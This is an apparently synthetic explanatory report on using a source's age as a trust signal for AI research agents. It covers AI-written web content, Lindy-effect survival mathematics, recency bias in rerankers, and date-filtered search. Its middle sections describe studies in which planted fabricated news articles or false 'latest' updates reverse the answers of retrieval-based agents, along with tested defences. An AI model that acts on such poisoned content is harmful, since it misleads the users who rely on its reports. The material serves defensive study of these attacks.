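# The age of a source as a trust signal for AI research agents

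## What the age of a source can tell a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that searches for sources, reads them and writes an answer or report with little human help. Google launched a commercial version, Gemini Deep Research, in late 2024, and OpenAI followed with Deep Research in February 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). An agent must decide which pages to believe, usually without knowing who wrote them or why. The age of a source is one possible guide. A ten-year-old text predates the spread of machine-written pages, and readers have had ten years to object to it. These are both reasons to trust an older source, though weaker ones than they first appear.

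In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce a research agent's work to three actions. The agent can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets. It can fetch the full text from one of those addresses, or it can stop. It repeats the first two actions until it has a pool of evidence, and a language model then writes the report from that pool. Fetching documents for a language model to use is called retrieval. OpenAI says its own agent works through hundreds of online sources for one report, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes.

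Even hundreds of pages are a tiny selection, and ordinary chatbots receive far fewer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When a prompt led to a search, ChatGPT sent about three queries and received 43 addresses in total, while Claude sent about two and received 17. Ten domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results, and ten supplied 32% of Grok's. The chatbots mostly cited pages on domains more popular than that of the average search result.

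Research agents already favor some sources over others, whether or not anyone designed them to, and this affects the quality of their answers. In experiments with DeepSeek models, *SourceBench* (2026) found that a non-reasoning model with a good search tool beat a reasoning model with a worse search tool. Typical failures of research agents, according to Yu, Tang and colleagues, include relying on whichever source came first or stood out most and leaving contradictions between sources unresolved. Tests rarely catch these failures. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

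### How much of the web machines now write

Cheap text makes the choice harder because it adds candidates and makes claims easy to repeat. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight language models on pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the social media version appeared twice, attributed both times to the same user, all 13 models switched to it. An instruction to disregard repetition weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original order. These are older models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and they had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. Even so, anyone who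 can generate a page for almost nothing can still put the same claim on fifty of them.

Estimates of how many such pages exist depend on what one counts. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. They ran 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots through a detector called Open Pangram. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. That sample includes many pages older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages published after that release, the share was 35%, according to the study's methodology.

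For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled addresses from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and ran a detector on the oldest archived copy of each. By mid-2025 the detector classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. This is only loosely comparable to Pew's 35%, which covers everything dated between late 2022 and July 2026. The firm Graphite, which counts only articles, says that about 50% of new ones are AI-generated and that this share has been level since early 2025 (The Star, *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened*, 2026).

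*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest and most thorough estimate. It scored 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, using two detectors and a statistical model that corrects for human text wrongly flagged and machine text missed. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This overall share can rise even if the AI share of new articles stays level, because each month's new pages dilute the older stock of human-written ones.

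Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages, about three times Pew's figure for the month before. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, so most of the gap presumably comes from differences in their corrections and in their rules for which pages count. The level is therefore still uncertain, although the direction of the trend is well established.

The machine-written share also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites that other sites link to least, and on 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu domains.

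AI search systems do cite AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages. Text could be extracted from 19,154 of them, and a detector flagged 3,056 of those, about 16%, as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figure is probably higher, because the same detector missed 31% of the articles in a test set from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. Only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources came from the 25 most-cited domains. The rest came from less-cited sites, most of which the systems cited only once or twice, and an agent that collects hundreds of sources presumably uses more of these sites.

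Dolezal and colleagues tested whether factual errors rose along with the share of AI text and found no significant relation, although three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed there was one. They did find that AI-written sites were more alike, with a similarity score 33% higher than that of other sites. This is a serious problem for a research agent even when the pages are accurate, because twenty pages that a model wrote from the same three originals look like twenty independent sources but provide only about as much evidence as three.

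### A simulation of retrieval under synthetic text

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated this situation on a small scale. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with reference answers, and used Google to find ten real web pages for each. A small, cheap language model then wrote twenty articles per question by merging random combinations of the real pages. It was told to write like a specialist in search-engine optimisation. The experimenters added the articles to each question's pool one at a time over twenty rounds, raising the synthetic share from zero to two-thirds.

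At each stage, two rankers picked the ten best pages. One was BM25, a long-established formula that scores pages by matching keywords, and the other was a language model. Another model answered the question from the ten pages, and a stronger one graded the answer.

| Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten, keyword ranker | Synthetic share of top ten, model ranker | Correct answers, keyword ranker | Correct answers, model ranker |
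|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Both rankers favoured the synthetic pages well beyond their share of the pool, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy held steady partly because the synthetic articles were more accurate to begin with. The grading model had found 67% of them factually correct, against 52% of the real pages, probably because an article merged from several pages has more chances to include the right answer. The variety of sources disappeared, which accuracy scores do not measure.

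In a second run, the model wrote clickbait articles and then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones, so that only 38% were correct. These hostile pages resemble what this report will call poisoned documents, texts planted so that a system will retrieve them and give a false answer. The language-model ranker kept them almost entirely out of the top ten. With the keyword ranker, they took 24% of the top-ten places when they made up half the pool and 19% when they made up two-thirds, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu, Kim and Kim acknowledge that they did not simulate expert attackers, who would tune their pages to the ranker.

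The simulation did not test an age filter, which is any rule that admits, excludes or ranks sources by age, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. A filter that admitted only pages from before the first round would leave the ten original pages, so accuracy would match the first row. If the excluded pages were well-made synthetic articles, the filter would restore the variety of sources but barely improve accuracy, and might even lower it by a point or two. If they were hostile pages, it would recover about 2.6 points with the keyword ranker. This modest gain assumes that the answers to the questions have not changed since the old pages appeared.

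### Three kinds of age and three rival signals

"The age of a source" can mean three things. The document date is when someone wrote or last changed the text. Site age is how long a web address has existed or been known to a search engine. Claim age is how long a statement has been in circulation, whichever document repeats it. These ages can differ for a single page. If a model writes an article this week from ten-year-old news reports, and the owner of a twenty-year-old site posts it, the document is days old, the claims are ten years old and the site is twenty years old.

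The document date is the natural one to use, but it is often missing. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of the pages in each of its samples, and site owners can enter any date they like. Dolezal and colleagues avoided the problem by dating pages from their first capture by the Internet Archive. A capture is independent evidence that the page existed by a certain day, though the page may be much older. Site age is easier to look up but is the least informative about any one text. Claim age is the most directly relevant to truth, but it isn't recorded in any field, so an agent would have to search for earlier documents that made the same statement.

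Besides age, a research agent could use provenance, citation-graph or reputation signals to judge whether to trust a source. A provenance signal is evidence of who made a document, when, and how it has changed, such as the cryptographic records of human origin that Dolezal and colleagues recommend. A citation-graph signal is a trust score computed from which documents link to or cite which others. For example, PageRank, which Visokay and colleagues use for their link figures, rates a site highly when other highly rated sites link to it. A reputation signal is a judgement of a publisher or author based on their record. Schuster and colleagues distinguish this from the credibility that people presume in a whole type of source, such as government agencies.

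An early date can count in a text's favour for two separate reasons. First, a page that can be shown to have existed before late 2022 almost certainly had a human author, though not necessarily a good one. Second, the page has lasted, but this counts in its favour only if we can explain why lasting should matter.

### The Lindy effect

The usual account is the Lindy effect, the pattern in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot described it in 1982 as "Lindy's Law", after an anecdote about comedians' careers and a delicatessen called Lindy's. The essayist Nassim Taleb developed it in *Antifragile* (2012). He gives the example of a book that has been in print for forty years and can be expected to stay in print for another forty. If it lasts ten more years, it can then be expected to last another fifty. Taleb applies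 this to anything that does not naturally perish, and he takes long survival as a sign of robustness.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, worked out when the pattern holds and why. The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something which has survived so far is removed or ends. If the hazard rate is a constant k, the probability of surviving to age t is

S(t) = e^(−kt).

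If something's hazard rate is constant, its age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. A radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years has the same chance of surviving another year as a new atom of the same isotope. If the hazard rate falls with age, each year something survives increases its expected remaining lifetime, which is the Lindy effect.

Ord shows that Lindy things need not grow tougher with time. A mixture of fragile and durable things is enough to produce the effect, even if no single one of them ever changes. Imagine a set of web pages with fixed hazard rates, half at 0.5 a year and half at 0.02. The average at the start is 0.26. After five years, 8% of the fragile pages and 90% of the durable ones remain, so the average hazard rate among the survivors has dropped to 0.06. After ten years it is 0.024.

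The general version replaces the two groups with a whole range of hazard rates, spread evenly between zero and some maximum K. Averaging e^(−kt) over that range gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which for large t is close to 1/(Kt). The hazard rate of the surviving group is then close to 1/t, so it halves whenever the age doubles. This needs some members with hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. If every rate lies above some fixed floor, the effect fades in the long run. It is otherwise hard to destroy. Ord finds it even where each member becomes more fragile with age, provided that the hazard rate grows no faster than a power of age. Human mortality in later life grows exponentially, which may be why human lifespans do not show the effect.

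The mixture explanation implies that age helps rank sources only when they differ in durability. Radioactive isotopes taken together show the Lindy effect, for example, but no single isotope does. Similarly, age may separate durable pages from fragile ones across the whole web but carry little information within a group of similar sites.

The best-known special case is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving to age t falls as a power of t:

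S(t) = (m/t)^a, for ages above a minimum m.

The expected remaining life at age t is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by the height of the curve at t. That works out as

t / (a − 1), for a greater than 1.

With a = 2, the expected remaining life equals the present age, which is the rule of Mandelbrot and Taleb. With a = 3 it is half the present age, and with a = 1.5 it is twice the present age. At a = 1 or below, the mean remaining life is infinite because a few extremely long-lived cases dominate it. The median is still finite, and at a = 1 it equals the present age. The mean and median can't both equal the present age for the same value of a, and the exponent should be measured for each class of source. For Wikipedia text, *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports a hazard rate that falls with age in every group of passages studied.

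Accurate predictions from age alone do not show that older things in a group have longer futures. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used only the ages of 44 Broadway plays running in 1993 to set a 95% range for each one's total run, and the 42 that had closed by 2016 all fell within their ranges. Ord points out that if you guess that something will last as long again as it already has, you will be too high half the time and too low half the time for any distribution, including human lifespans. For people the guess is useless despite this balance, since it predicts that a five-year-old will live only five more years.

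### Why survival is not truth

A research agent needs to know whether a page's claims are true, and it has little use for knowing how long the page will stay up. Inferring truth from how long a page will last requires an assumption about what makes claims disappear.

Suppose editors, site owners and critics between them remove false claims at a rate f per year and true claims at a rate g. A false claim then survives to age t with probability e^(−ft), and a true one with probability e^(−gt). Express the chance that a claim is true as odds, the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, learning that the claim has survived to age t multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two survival probabilities:

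e^(−gt) / e^(−ft) = e^((f − g)t).

With illustrative values of f = 0.20 and g = 0.02, five years of survival multiply the odds that a claim is true by e^0.9, or about 2.5. A claim that began at even odds now has a 71% chance of being true, while one that began with a one-in-five chance has reached only 38%. Even under fairly vigilant checking, a claim from a poor source can survive five years and still be more likely false than true.

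The formula depends entirely on the difference between f and g. If nobody checks the claims, pages vanish only for reasons such as a company closing or a hosting bill going unpaid. False and true claims then disappear at the same rate, so f equals g and the multiplier stays at one however old the page is. A neglected page can be fifteen years old without anyone having checked what it says.

The difference can also be negative. A local newspaper's accurate archive may go offline when the paper closes, while a misleading sales page stays up because it still earns money. With f = 0.02 and g = 0.10, five years of survival reduce the odds by a third.

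The mixture argument from the Lindy effect also applies to false claims, and it makes age less informative for the agent, because some false claims are harder to catch than others. Suppose the average removal rate is still 0.20, but half the false claims have a rate of 0.38 and the other half have a rate of 0.02, the same as true claims. The easily caught ones are removed early. After that, waiting longer does not help the agent distinguish the remaining false claims from true ones.

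| Years survived | False claims all equally easy to catch | Half easy, half hard | Nobody checks | True claims vanish faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 37 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Each entry is the factor by which survival multiplies the odds of truth. In the third column, that factor never exceeds two, no matter how much time passes. This column is probably more realistic wherever any checking happens, and it suggests that most of the increase comes in the first few years of exposure. That gives an agent some reason to prefer five-year-old sources to one-year-old sources, but almost no reason to prefer twenty-year-old sources to ten-year-old ones.

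The formula also treats truth as fixed, but many claims become false after they are written, such as who holds a ministerial post or what dose of a drug is recommended. A genuine text that was once correct but has since been superseded is a stale document, and its survival record does not distinguish it from a text that is still correct.

Finally, t has to measure how long a particular claim has stayed in place while people able to remove it were reading. Neither the domain's registration date nor the date in the page's code can substitute for this. If the owner of a twenty-year-old site posted a new statement last week, t is one week, which multiplies the odds of truth by 1.003 at the rates in the first example.

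## Language models that favour the newest source

AI search products typically cite pages less than a year old, so an agent that preferred older sources would have to overcome this tendency. Its cause is less clear. The language model might favour recent dates, the search engine might supply mostly recent pages, or users might mostly ask about recent things. An instruction to the model could correct only the first of these.

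### The 2025 reranking experiment

Many search systems work in two stages. A fast method such as BM25 fetches perhaps a hundred passages, then a language model, called a reranker, puts them in order. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a publication date alone could change that order. They had seven models rank the top 100 passages for each of 129 questions from two standard test collections, TREC Deep Learning 2021 and 2022.

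They then put an invented date in front of every passage and had the model rank the list again. The passage at the bottom got 1 January 2025, the one above it 1 January 2024, and so on up to the top passage, which got 1 January 1926. The order should have stayed roughly the same if the model ignored the dates, and would have reversed if it ranked the newest first by date alone.

With all seven models, the top ten passages became newer on average, by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) and 4.78 years (LLaMA3-8B). Larger models shifted less than smaller ones from the same developer. Every model moved at least one passage by more than 60 places, and GPT-3.5-turbo moved one by 95.

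The average shift of 4.78 years is smaller than it sounds. The dates were one year apart, so the passages in the new top ten had previously ranked 4.78 places lower on average. A single passage climbing from 58th place into the top ten would have about the same effect. Reversing the whole list would have made the top ten 90 years newer.

The design also exaggerates the effect of dates. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved into the top ten made that group newer, whatever the reason for the move. Even random reshuffling would make the top of the list newer and the bottom older, which is the pattern the paper presents as evidence of bias. Some reshuffling was likely even if the dates had no effect, since the second ranking started from the order the first had produced. A control run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much, but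 the paper does not report one.

A second test, on pairs of passages, comes closer to isolating the effect of the date. Four open-weight models each chose between two passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. The experimenters then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. LLaMA3-8B reversed its choice in 25% of cases on average, LLaMA3-70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. Because the old date always went to the model's first choice, some of these reversals may have been close calls that any added text would have changed. Dates probably influenced these models, but by less than these percentages suggest.

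All seven models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. Researchers still cite the result as if it described current systems. For example, *Asking For An Old Friend*, a 2026 study of legal question answering, relies on it when listing recency bias among the field's present challenges.

### Tests on newer models

The closest test on current models concerns answers rather than rankings. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, such as one listing an ice hockey player's old team and one listing the new team. Each version carried the date of its last edit and a "collection date", the day someone had supposedly downloaded it. The question asked about a particular day when the newer version already existed. The correct answer depended only on the edit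 dates.

The experimenters gave one version a collection date that matched the day in the question, gave the other version the following day, and then swapped the two. When the older version had the matching date, five open-weight models gave the right answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, within the margin of error.

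The matching date misled the open models whether it was the earlier or the later of the two, so this is not quite a preference for the newest source. But the test does show that the strongest models can answer correctly despite an irrelevant date, while smaller ones often cannot. Reasoning seems to account for part of the difference, since letting the open model Qwen3.5 reason before answering cut its loss from 30 points to 11. A date may therefore still easily mislead an agent that uses a small, fast model to sort pages, even if a much stronger model writes the report.

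In other tests, models favoured older information. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its provinces and wards. With reasoning switched off, nine of twelve models gave only the outdated answer in 41% to 99% of cases, even when given a date after the reform. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 1%. Putting the current date in the question instead of the system prompt helped six of the eight models tested this way. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), several models cited older papers than human scientists did. The gap was usually widest for citations that contrasted one finding with another, where it reached 2.8 years for GPT-5.1.

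These results are compatible with a bias towards recent dates. A model's knowledge comes from its training data, which is always somewhat old, whereas the date on a retrieved page is a cue in its input, so a model can have outdated knowledge and still give too much weight to a recent date.

### How old the cited pages are

For *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) collected about two million citations over six months. Among the roughly 101,000 with usable dates, the median age of the cited page was 5.1 months for Claude, 6.0 for the AI summaries in Google's search results, 7.8 for Gemini and 8.0 for ChatGPT. The gap was wider for pages about prices, where Claude's median was 3.3 months and ChatGPT's was 14. All the questions were about business software, and Moore and Dunne's firm works for companies that sell it. Software changes quickly, so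 the medians would probably be higher for history or mathematics.

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI answer engines with ordinary Google search, using 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars.

| System | Electronics: median age in days | Electronics: share of pages with a date | Cars: median age in days | Cars: share of pages with a date |
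|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 | 93% | 148 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 93% | 162 | 73% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 | 63% | 217 | 43% |
| Google | 130 | 62% | 493 | 44% |

The AI engines cited newer pages than Google returned in both fields. However, the researchers could not extract a date from more than half of Google's pages about cars, so the ages of those pages are unknown. The samples also differ, since the AI figures cover only cited pages, while Google's cover all its top results. The researchers asked for rankings of the best products, for which any search system should return recent pages.

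A page's date may not reflect when its substance last changed. As Fang and colleagues note, most page updates are minor edits, and these can reset the displayed date. Website owners have long reset dates this way to rank higher in search results. A set of sources with a median age of five months may therefore include many older texts with new dates.

### Where the preference for new pages enters

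*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recency barely predicted which of the pages ChatGPT retrieved it would go on to cite. The researchers ran 80 questions 20 times each through two versions of ChatGPT and recorded both the retrieved and the cited pages. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction, recency scored 0.48 for ChatGPT 5.3 and 0.54 for ChatGPT 5.5.

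The search step matters more. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet services to a small OpenAI model with web search, and every page it cited came from its own search. It consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It added the current year to 23% of its search queries, compared with 2% for a small Gemini model. A query that contains "2026" tends to return pages that mention 2026, so the model can skew the results towards new pages before reading any.

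When researchers compared pages only with others on the same website, age had a small and unstable effect. Chen and Koudas found that older pages received about 5% fewer citations per standard deviation of age, but this result failed one of their five robustness checks. Moore and Dunne found that older pages gained citations during most of the study period but lost them in the final month. Overall, the evidence suggests that the preference for newer sources comes more from queries and search indexes than from the model's choice among retrieved pages. If so, an age filter applied only to the retrieved pages would have few old ones to choose from, and the agent would need to search for older material from the start.

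Some designers build a preference for certain dates into the ranking. *FRESCO* (2026) describes a system called TempRALM that adds a bonus to a document's relevance score, and the bonus grows as the document's date gets closer to that of the query. For a question about the present, this favours the newest documents. A more selective design appears in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026), which deals with searches for scientific papers. It first sorts each question into one of three types: current, survey-like or foundational. It then computes two scores from a paper's age:

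recency = e^(−age/h₁)

foundation = 1 − e^(−age/h₂)

The constants h₁ and h₂ set how quickly the scores change. If both are three years, a one-year-old paper scores 0.72 for recency and 0.28 for foundation, while a ten-year-old paper scores 0.04 and 0.96. The type of question decides how much each score counts, so an agent could favour old papers on the origins of a method and new ones on its latest results. The approach did not work well at first. Some versions made the rankings much worse, which the paper attributes to poorly chosen weights.

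### False updates and a forecasting experiment

Favouring newer sources is usually sensible because it helps to avoid stale documents, but attackers can exploit this preference. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *KEPo* that planted falsehoods can mislead AI systems by posing as the latest development. A genuine correction and a false one are both recent and both contradict older pages, so neither feature can be used to tell them apart.

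The problem is worst where there are no older pages to compare. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) studied AI systems that forecast events from news. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 about sports, politics and the economy, taken from prediction markets and a forecasting benchmark. For each question, a language model wrote one false news article that supported a chosen outcome. The experimenters kept everything in private archives, off the web.

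When a model read the false article alongside four genuine passages, it reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had contradicted the article, and 74% of the others. Some forecasts change between runs anyway, but rerunning the share-price questions without the article reversed only 17%. The article's novelty explains only part of the effect, since a genuine new article in the same position changed 22% of decisions about shares, while a false one changed 64%. All five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, were current-generation or close to it.

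More thorough searching made systems more likely to find the false article. A forecaster that searched once found it in 17% of runs. Rebuilt versions of two commercial systems, which send out several searchers with different queries, found it in 88% and 90%. Research agents also send many queries, so they may be similarly exposed. However, these rates come from archives of a few thousand passages, and a single article would be harder to find on the open web.

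On the share-price questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the false article supported the wrong outcome and rose from 46% to 86% when it supported the right one. Average accuracy hardly changed, because the false articles happened to support the right outcome about half the time, so someone who monitored only the overall score would not notice the attack.

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. In the first, the model examines each passage separately and discards any it judges fabricated. In the second, the system splits the archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each, and reports the median. A single false article can then affect only one of the eight forecasts.

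| Defence | Reversals without defence | Reversals with defence | Decisions changed when there is no attack | Decisions changed by a plain second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out suspect passages | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Split the archive | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |

The filter caught nearly all the false articles, but it also discarded 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles. The model was trained before the events in the news, so it couldn't do much to distinguish real reports from invented ones. Attackers could get round either defence with small changes. The two defences together held against four false articles but were weaker against sixteen, when 18% of opposing forecasts were reversed, compared with 9% in a plain second run. Splitting also requires control of the archive, which an agent that searches the open web does not have.

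### Would a waiting period help?

A waiting period is an age filter that holds back new material until it has been public for a set time. Zhang and Stadie mention a related possible defence, which is to give passages more weight the longer they have been in the search index, but they did not test it.

In their set-up, each archive held the genuine news of the two weeks before the forecast. A two-week waiting period would have blocked any false article published in that time, but also all the genuine news. A one-week period would have removed about half the genuine news, assuming it was spread evenly over the fortnight, which is still more than the passage filter discarded. An attacker who knew the question early enough could also get around the one-week period by publishing before it began.

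A shorter wait could work for stories that people would quickly expose if they were false. In 2021 a fake press release announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, whose price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story. Suppose people expose such falsehoods at a rate of f per day and hardly ever reject true stories. By the formula in the previous section, t days without exposure multiply a story's odds of being true by e^(ft). Three days multiply the odds by about 20 if f = 1, but by only 1.06 for an obscure claim with f = 0.02. The agent must also look for a denial, because the false story may stay online after the company denies it.

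Waiting three days is less of a drawback for longer forecasts, since it takes up nearly half of a one-week forecast but only a tenth of a 30-day one. However, the attack was also somewhat weaker over the longer period, reversing 54% of opposing forecasts at 30 days compared with 72% at seven.

For a task that needs today's news, a more promising rule would hold back only claims that rest on a single new source, until an independent source confirmed them or the waiting period ended. In one of the rebuilt commercial systems, the component that reviews the individual forecasts flagged the event as having only one source or missing from other coverage in 29% of attacked runs, but it almost never changed the forecast as a result. An agent following the rule would have to count rewritten copies of one story as a single source, and it would be late with some genuine exclusives. Zhang and Stadie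 suggest discounting single-source events, but nobody has yet measured how much genuine news such a rule would delay.

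## Searching only the web from before ChatGPT

A cut-off date admits only material from before a fixed day, so it is stricter than a waiting period, which eventually admits every page. The best-known example is Slop Evader, a browser extension by the artist Tega Brain. It limits Google searches to pages dated before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The extension was new in December 2025, when ProPakistani's *This Browser Extension Can Help You Avoid “AI Slop” Online* (2025) described it. By May 2026 it had 5,162 users on Firefox, and Chrome Web Store's *Slop Evader* page lists another 10,000. In *Slop Evader*, her description for Firefox users, Brain writes that people must now ask of everything they see whether it is real, how old it is and where it came from.

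Alan Levine of CogDogBlog tried the extension and found that it only adds date settings to the address of an ordinary Google search, which anyone can do by hand. The results therefore depend on the dates Google attaches to pages, and some of those are wrong. When Levine searched for Antigravity, a programming tool, he got pages dated before the cut-off whose descriptions mentioned Gemini 3, a model Google released in late 2025. Google dated one of the sites to 2009, but Levine found no trace of it in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. Another search returned the announcement of ChatGPT itself, because Google's date range includes the final day.

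### The comparison with steel

John Graham-Cumming, a programmer who joined the board of the internet company Cloudflare in 2025, took a different approach in March 2023, when he set up a website that catalogues material from before AI-generated text became widespread. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025) recounts his comparison of this material to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, and after the first nuclear explosions, traces of fallout in the air ended up in the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel. A laboratory in Richland, Washington, for example, has a shielded room made partly from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana.

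The analogy explains why a date could matter even if the old material was ordinary when it was new. But fallout has declined since most nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere, and new steel is now clean enough for nearly all uses. The machine-written share of the web is still rising. Instruments can also measure a piece of steel's radioactivity directly, whatever its age, while text has no equally reliable test because AI detectors miss many machine-written articles.

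The date is an imperfect substitute for such a test. The Associated Press was publishing automated reports on company earnings by June 2015. Pant, a former technology chief at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, points out that an article from 2021 may involve automation and one from 2025 may involve none.

### What a cut-off date screens for

Under Lindy reasoning, a page earns more credit for each year it lasts. A cut-off date treats a page from the week before ChatGPT's release the same as one from 1996, and in 2050 it will still exclude a page from January 2023. American courts also use a fixed date, 1 January 1998, for one rule on old documents, but Slop Evader's date has the narrower purpose of making it likely that a human wrote the text.

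Humans also wrote plenty of bad text. As one of Levine's readers commented, marketing departments were producing low-quality pages for search engines long before ChatGPT. A search with the cut-off still returns those pages, along with older propaganda and hoaxes.

Pages that pass the filter have been public for at least four years, and their survival is some evidence that their claims are true. At the removal rates in the earlier example, surviving four years roughly doubles the odds that a claim is true, provided someone has been checking the page.

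The filter also excludes a lot of human writing. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release. At that rate, a perfectly accurate cut-off would discard almost two apparently human pages for every machine-written one.

Restricting an agent's searches also doesn't restrict what its language model already knows. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave agents the abstracts of major scientific papers with half or three-quarters of the words missing. The agents could use Google to fill the gaps, but only up to a cutoff date three years before publication, at publication, or three years after it. The cutoff affected the results, though less for stronger models. The models were all from 2024 or earlier. When a search returned little of use, the agents relied on what their models had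 learned in training. An agent restricted to the web of 2022 would presumably do the same, and its model may have learned from later, partly machine-written pages.

### How to establish a date, and how to fake one

An agent can look for four kinds of evidence about when a page appeared.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the page's text or code | When the owner says the page appeared or last changed | Often missing; owners may forget to update it, or reset it after a trivial edit | Enter a different date |
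| First crawl | That something existed at the address by that day | The text may have changed completely since | Buy an old address and replace its contents |
| Archived copy | That the saved text was at the address on that day | The page may be much older than the copy | Change parts that the archive loads from the live web |
| Signed timestamp | That an exact file existed by that time | The file may be much older than its timestamp | Steal the signing key |

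A search engine or archive records the date of its first crawl, when its software first visits an address. That date is useful evidence of a site's age, but it does not show when the current text was written.

An archived copy is better evidence because someone other than the site owner saved the text and recorded the date. But if the archive failed to save a script or image, a visitor's browser may load the current version from the live web, and whoever controls that file can change what appears on a page that looks years old. An agent can reduce this risk by reading only the saved text and running no scripts. A missing copy proves little, since archives miss many pages and sometimes remove others at the owner's request.

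To get a signed timestamp, a publisher computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter. A timestamping service adds the time to the hash and signs both with a secret key. Anyone who later has the file can recompute the hash and check the signature. This makes backdating difficult, but a fraudster could still timestamp ten contradictory predictions and publish only the one that came true. The method also can't verify the age of the many pages from before 2022 that nobody timestamped.

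None of this evidence establishes that a text is correct. Pant gives the example of a newspaper that reports 300 people at a council hearing and corrects the figure to 30 the next day. A valid signature on the first report would show that nobody had altered it since signing, but the figure would still be wrong.

### An audit of date-filtered search

Researchers who test forecasting systems relied on search-engine date filters long before Slop Evader. They often use questions whose outcomes are already known, because waiting for new events takes months. The system must then have access only to what was available when the question opened; otherwise it could look up the answer.

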